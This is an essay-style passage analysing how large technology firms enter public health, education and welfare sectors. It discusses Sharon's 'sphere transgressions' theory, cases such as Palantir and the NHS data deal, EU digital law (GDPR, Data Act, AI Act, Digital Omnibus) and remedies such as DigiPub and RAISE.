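None of these harms to integrity requires a technology company. Suppose a public hospital runs an openly available model on its own computers, keeps all the data and can change the system whenever it likes. No supplier can raise the price or withdraw the service, so the hospital has kept most of its autonomy. But if it uses the model to replace conversations between nurses and patients, patients lose those conversations just as they would with a commercial product. The Bluetooth contact-tracing apps had the same problem.

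Careful design does not remove the concern either. The developers of Rosa, a chatbot for people considering genetic tests for hereditary breast and ovarian cancer, involved its future users in every step. Users found it easy to operate, but *Patients' and healthcare professionals' experiences with implementing the Rosa chatbot* found that fear of missing out on human contact remained a barrier to its use. This fear suggests that patients want something from a consultation besides clear information, although it does not prove that anyone has lost human contact.

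Accountability is another problem, and public ownership only partly solves it. At the Harvard panel, the philosopher Carissa Véliz said that when a medical chatbot is in charge and something goes wrong, it becomes much harder to hold anyone responsible. Voters can remove the politicians who oversee a public hospital, but not a company's directors. But a patient who received bad advice from the hospital's own chatbot would have trouble finding anyone responsible for it.

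### Palantir and the return to the public

Palantir, an American data-analysis company, has moved into health, humanitarian aid and law. In the special issue that Stevens and colleagues introduce, the philosopher Marjolein Lanzing uses the idea of sphere transgressions to criticise its expansion into health. She argues that data-protection law misses the main dangers: that the public gets no return, that the company becomes dominant and that health services come to depend on it. She considers Palantir a particularly pernicious example.

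Kraaijeveld and Sharon describe a bargain the NHS made with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Palantir early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The companies were to provide analysis to help the NHS keep track of hospital beds, oxygen capacity and ventilators, and in return they got access to NHS data to train AI models. At least originally, the agreement also gave them property rights in those models, so the NHS would later have had to pay to use models its own data had helped create.

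Kraaijeveld and Sharon call this "paying twice", because the public first pays to collect medical data and then pays again for products that companies train on it. They concede that many of these products might not exist without the partnership, but say that this does not make the second payment fair. The argument is persuasive, but it does not show that the second payment should be zero, since the company also does work that somebody has to pay for. The example also doesn't show what the NHS eventually paid, only what it had agreed to.

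Software that counts ventilators does not replace conversations with patients, and hospital managers already wanted the count, so the concern is mostly about autonomy and money. Most of Lanzing's worries would disappear if the NHS owned equivalent software and had the staff to run it. The main worry about chatbots would remain even if they were publicly owned. The two kinds of worry are not fully separate, because data-planning tools can change what managers pay attention to, but distinguishing them helps in choosing a remedy. Better contracts can secure a fairer return for the NHS, but they don't settle how much of a nurse's job should be talking to patients.

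### Schools and welfare offices

Bingel, a learning application used in Dutch schools that adapts exercises to how well each pupil is doing, raises both concerns. In the same special issue, Kerssens and van Dijck use Bingel to show how local and national school systems are merging into an international digital market, where data accumulates across borders. Even if each school chooses its software sensibly, no school, and perhaps no education ministry, controls the infrastructure that these choices together create.

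Kerssens and van Dijck are mainly concerned with markets and infrastructure, but Sharon's theory can also be applied to teaching itself. When software selects a pupil's next exercise, it takes over a decision that a teacher might have based on knowing that the child was tired or bored. A ministry could build its own software, keep all the data within the country and still take that decision away from teachers. But a teacher with 30 pupils cannot choose a separate exercise for each, and may be glad of the help.

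Oldenhof, Kersing and van Zoonen describe an "institutional void" in digital welfare, where the legal, ethical and quality procedures of welfare states are inadequate for digital problems. From two case studies, they conclude that sphere transgressions make vulnerable citizens more vulnerable in this void, and they urge officials to heed "soft signals" before harm grows. A government with weak procedures would have trouble supervising software, whether its own or a company's.

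### Why public services invite the firms in

Public bodies usually have their own reasons for adopting these systems, beyond companies' sales efforts. *Digital Futures in an Ageing Society* draws on interviews with care workers in Sweden, who described eldercare as close to catastrophe. Some saw technology as progress, but others saw it as the only possible response to shortages of money and staff. One specialist dementia nurse, already convinced that digitalisation was urgent, expected a "total crisis" within five or six years and hoped that municipalities would work with universities or innovators to test new ideas.

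This kind of demand, which Stevens and colleagues also stress, makes it harder to call the firms intruders. But it does not mean that a hospital has freely chosen everything that follows. An institution in a crisis has little bargaining power and may accept terms it would otherwise refuse. The NHS, for example, made its data agreement during a pandemic.

Public bodies have some bargaining power because companies need their datasets and medical expertise. But *A scoping review of ethical aspects of public-private partnerships in digital health* finds that large technology companies increasingly hire experts away from leading public organisations, and that this "brain drain" makes public healthcare more dependent on industry. The industry's recruitment may therefore be partly responsible for the shortage of digital skills that leads hospitals to call in technology firms, although it does not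 cause the shortage of nurses.

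## European digital law and proposals to protect public sectors

The European Union regulates technology firms more heavily than most governments do, but Sharon and Gellert, a legal scholar at Radboud University, argued in *Regulating Big Tech expansionism?* (2023) that its laws largely fail to address what happens when these firms move into hospitals and schools. They described three risks that remain even when a firm handles personal data properly. The public sector may get too little in return for what it contributes, such as patient data. Firms may reshape a sector to suit their own interests. Public bodies may come to depend on firms for basic goods such as health care.

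Sharon and Gellert suspect that the gap is inherent in the EU's strategy, according to *Regulating Big Tech expansionism?* (2023), a lecture announcement from the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR). The strategy concentrates on data protection, political and civil rights, and fair markets. But a firm can gain influence over a sector without handling personal data, as the contact-tracing interface showed. Socio-economic rights, such as the right to health care, may be in more danger than political ones. Sharon and Gellert also want to protect health and education from market and technological ways of thinking, rather than treat them as markets that need fairer competition.

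Their article appeared in August 2023, before the EU adopted the final versions of the Data Act and the AI Act, both of which now matter to the argument.

### A hospital rents an AI system

An invented example shows what the laws cover. A public hospital rents an AI system from a large cloud company that transcribes consultations, writes the notes and suggests which patients doctors should see again soonest. The system works well, and the company breaks no law. The contract lets the company use anonymised records to improve its products.

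The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, protects the patients. The hospital needs a legal basis for processing their records, and the company may process identifiable records on the hospital's behalf only as the hospital instructs. But the GDPR does not cover truly anonymous data, so the company can train its models on the anonymised records. Nothing in the GDPR entitles the hospital to a share of the proceeds.

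This law may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR, the Data Act, the AI Act and the rules on cookies. Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes it as a way to cut companies' compliance costs. The changes to the AI Act became law separately in July 2026, but those to the GDPR have not. The member states agreed on their negotiating position only on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. A narrower definition would put more of the hospital's records outside the law's protection. The European Parliament has had trouble agreeing on its own position. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt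 Näringsliv, reported that Parliament's negotiations had paused after a split in the largest party group.

The Digital Markets Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers", the companies behind the largest platforms, for each service that the Commission designates. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether to designate the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft. If it designates the one the hospital uses, the company may not obstruct customers who want to switch, or use their non-public data to compete with them. This would make it easier for the hospital to find another supplier, but it would not give doctors any more say over what the system does, because the Act aims to keep markets open and fair.

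The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, deals with dependence more directly. Cloud customers can leave with at most two months' notice, and the provider has to help them move. From January 2027, it may no longer charge them for switching. The hospital can therefore take its data elsewhere, but the right to export data doesn't cover the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property, so the provider keeps the model. A replacement might rank patients differently, and the hospital would have to test it and retrain its staff. The right to leave also does little to reduce dependence if every alternative comes from a similar company on similar terms.

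The AI Act regulates AI according to the risks it poses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes uses as high-risk if they can seriously threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. Software that helps doctors decide whom to see first would probably count as a high-risk medical device. Its supplier would have to manage risks, use suitable training data and make human oversight possible.

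Those duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, AI medical devices now have until 2 August 2028, a year longer than before. Until then the hospital has to rely on medical-device law. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as education and access to essential services, replacing the original date of August 2026.

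One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and concludes that the delay only gives Brussels more time. Sharon and Gellert make a different complaint, which has little to do with the delay. Even in full force, the Act would not require anyone to ask whether automatic notes change what doctors and patients talk about.

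### How much of the three risks remains

The law does least to secure returns to the public. The hospital is free to bargain for a discount or a share of revenue, but a single hospital has little power against a large cloud company. The European Health Data Space, the EU's scheme for sharing health data, does not solve this problem. Companies will be able to apply for access to health data for purposes that include training AI, mostly from 2029. The bodies that grant access may charge fees in proportion to the cost of supplying the data, regardless of what the resulting products are worth. Companies will have to publish their results, which gives the public some return, but health services may still "pay twice" for products built on their patients' records.

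Sharon and Gellert's point about rights and the reshaping of sectors needs qualifying, because the AI Act does protect some socio-economic interests. Its list of high-risk uses includes scoring exams and helping to decide who gets essential public services. The Act protects a person from being wrongly refused a service, but it offers little help when the service gets worse for everyone.

The Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions comes closest to a rule for a particular sphere. The same technology is lawful in many other settings, so EU lawmakers have already accepted that something can be wrong in a school without being wrong everywhere. They could write more such rules. However, a ban suits a practice that a school should almost never adopt, and is less useful for automatic note-taking, where a lot depends on what doctors do with the time they save.

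Since 2023, EU law has advanced most on dependence on technology suppliers, mainly because of the Data Act. The EU's rules for finance show that it could go further. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and insurers need an exit plan for outside technology services that support their critical functions. European financial supervisors can also inspect the cloud companies on which the sector relies most, and penalise those that refuse to cooperate. Hospitals have cybersecurity duties under EU law, but their suppliers face no comparable supervision. Because the EU already supervises banks' suppliers, this gap looks more like a political choice than an inherent limit of its approach.

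American state laws on frontier AI do not address these risks either. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents, which do not include a hospital's dependence on its supplier.

### Protecting sectors, and the DigiPub project

Data protection law protects people whose data firms process, and competition law protects consumers and fair market practices. Stevens and colleagues propose also protecting the spheres themselves, with their particular values, goods, forms of expertise and purposes. Their editorial states this as a principle and does not turn it into legal duties.

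In the invented hospital, the principle might mean that doctors, nurses and patients discuss what note-taking contributes to a consultation before the hospital signs a contract. Some doctors may find that writing the notes helps them think, while others may be glad to look at the patient instead of a screen. The contract could limit what the hospital pays for later products trained on its records, and require a yearly check on how much time doctors spend with patients. These conditions apply the theory, but Sharon's group did not propose them.

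In February 2026 Sharon won a Vici grant, a large personal grant from the Dutch Research Council, to develop the approach in a project called DigiPub. According to iHub's *Prof. Tamar Sharon Awarded Prestigious NWO VICI Grant* (2026), the researchers will study how digitalisation affects the autonomy and integrity of three sectors: health, education and public administration. They will build a theory of justice by combining their findings with several traditions in moral philosophy that divide society into spheres. They also intend to produce recommendations and assessment tools for practitioners, policymakers and technology developers.

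DigiPub grew out of dissatisfaction with two popular remedies. One is digital sovereignty, a state's or institution's control over the digital systems it relies on. iHub objects that nobody has made clear what digital sovereignty should mean in different public sectors. A hospital may care most about keeping its systems running during a dispute with a supplier, while a school may care more about who chooses the exercises.

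Companies can also easily adopt the term. *Sovereignty-as-a-service* argues that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have turned sovereignty into a product by selling governments cloud services with the promise of greater control over their data and infrastructure. A customer may gain some real control this way but still depend on the same company. The Dutch legal scholar Reijer Passchier thinks that talk of sovereignty has not reduced this dependence so far. In Leiden University's *EU wants to limit influence of Big Tech and strengthen its own* (2026), he says that Europeans are becoming more aware of the risks but keep increasing their exposure to them. Even full sovereignty would protect only a sector's autonomy, since a hospital can damage care with software it owns.

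The other remedy is to build general "public values" into digital systems. iHub objects that such values apply across sectors and miss what is particular to each, such as empathy and continuity of care in medicine, or socialisation and personal development in education. The invented hospital could pass a check for privacy, fairness and transparency and still lose continuity of care, if good automatic notes made it easy to send patients to a different doctor each time. A school could pass the same check even if its pupils spent so long on individual exercises that they had less practice at getting along with one another.

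This is a good argument for adding sector-specific values to the general ones, but not for replacing them. Someone also has to define a sector's values. Its professionals are the obvious candidates because they know the work best, but they may use "medical values" to defend old habits or their own jobs. Patients and pupils would need to have a say too.

### Who would judge a transgression

DigiPub's stated aims don't specify who would use its assessment tools, or what those users could do if they found a transgression. Taylor, Martin and colleagues, who write about "sector transgressions", also consider data protection and competition law inadequate. They call for an approach that can detect firms' incursions into public sectors, assign responsibility and provide remedies for the harm. Researchers can do much of the detecting, as Sphere Transgression Watch already does, but assigning responsibility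 and enforcing a remedy require legal authority.

Governments are badly placed to judge whether technology companies should be in a public sector such as health, because they often invite the companies in. In her 2020 paper, Sharon described a "governance surplus", in which technical expertise gives companies a say in political decisions as well as in medicine. In March 2020, the White House asked representatives of Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Amazon to join meetings of its COVID-19 task force. British officials invited the same companies and Palantir to present their offers that week.

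An independent health inspectorate might do better, since it knows medicine and does not buy the software. It could demand to see contracts, require exit plans and order a review after a system's first year. The evidence it needs should depend on the action it plans to take. A "red flag" may be enough to make a hospital publish its contract, but cancelling the contract should require proof of harm or a serious danger of it. Reviews also take time and money, and patients lose out if a review delays a useful system. Sharon's group has not yet said how to weigh these drawbacks against the benefits of review.

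### Public computing power for research

Some European proposals would give the public sector resources of its own instead of regulating its suppliers. In April 2024 the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors recommended a European institute for AI in science, spread across several sites, to give researchers computing power, high-quality data and technical support. In November 2025 the Commission launched a pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which is meant to bring together computing power, data, talent and research funding. The pilot began with €107 million.

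RAISE's funding is small next to what companies spend. Microsoft alone planned to invest about $80 billion in AI data centres in its 2025 financial year, so RAISE will not close the compute gap. But many scientists do not need to train a frontier model, and even modest public computing power could help them. A public institute could also award computing time on scientific merit and require open publication, which would give the public a clearer return on its money.

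Of the measures discussed here, this one fits the AI research case best because it gives scientists an alternative, which no data protection or competition law can do by itself. Some dependence would remain, because public supercomputers also run largely on chips from American companies such as Nvidia. The measure would not help the doctors and patients in the invented hospital.

### Public utilities and the Oversight Board

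Alexandre de Streel, a professor of European law at the University of Namur, takes a more favourable view of existing law, holding that EU platform regulation already resembles public utility regulation. The comparison is partly justified, because the Digital Markets Act singles out companies that others cannot easily avoid and makes them open up their services, much as telecoms law does with network operators. But utility regulators often also control prices and require companies to serve everyone. The Act places no general duty on a cloud company to keep serving a hospital at a regulated price.

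Lawmakers could add such duties, which would make the hospital much less vulnerable but would not address the risk that the software reshapes its work. An electricity regulator can guarantee a hospital's power supply without considering how its nurses work. Software that writes notes and ranks patients affects nurses' work far more than electricity does, so guaranteeing its supply is not enough.

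Counter-transgression raises a different difficulty for Sharon's account. Ortolani distinguishes two ways in which technology companies deal with legal disputes. When they help to modernise the existing courts, technology crosses into the sphere of law. When they set up their own bodies to replace the courts, he sees a counter-transgression of law into the digital sphere, because a company has to take on legal ideas and expertise to run its own tribunal. One might have expected the opposite classification, since a company that replaces a court seems to take more from the law than one that sells it software. According to AlgoSoc, a later article, *The Rise of Technology Courts*, also uses the idea of spheres, but to examine how digitisation and technology companies are changing traditional courts.

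Facebook's Oversight Board shows that counter-transgression can give outside experts influence over a company, but within limits the company set. Lawyers and other outside experts on the board review the company's decisions about posts. Meta must follow their rulings on individual posts, but it can reject their policy recommendations, and it set up the trust that funds the board.

A cloud company could appoint doctors and nurses to a board with the power to block changes to its hospital software. This would bring medical expertise into the company, where many decisions about the software are made, which data protection cannot do. But unless the law required such a board, the company could narrow the board's powers or close it whenever it became inconvenient.
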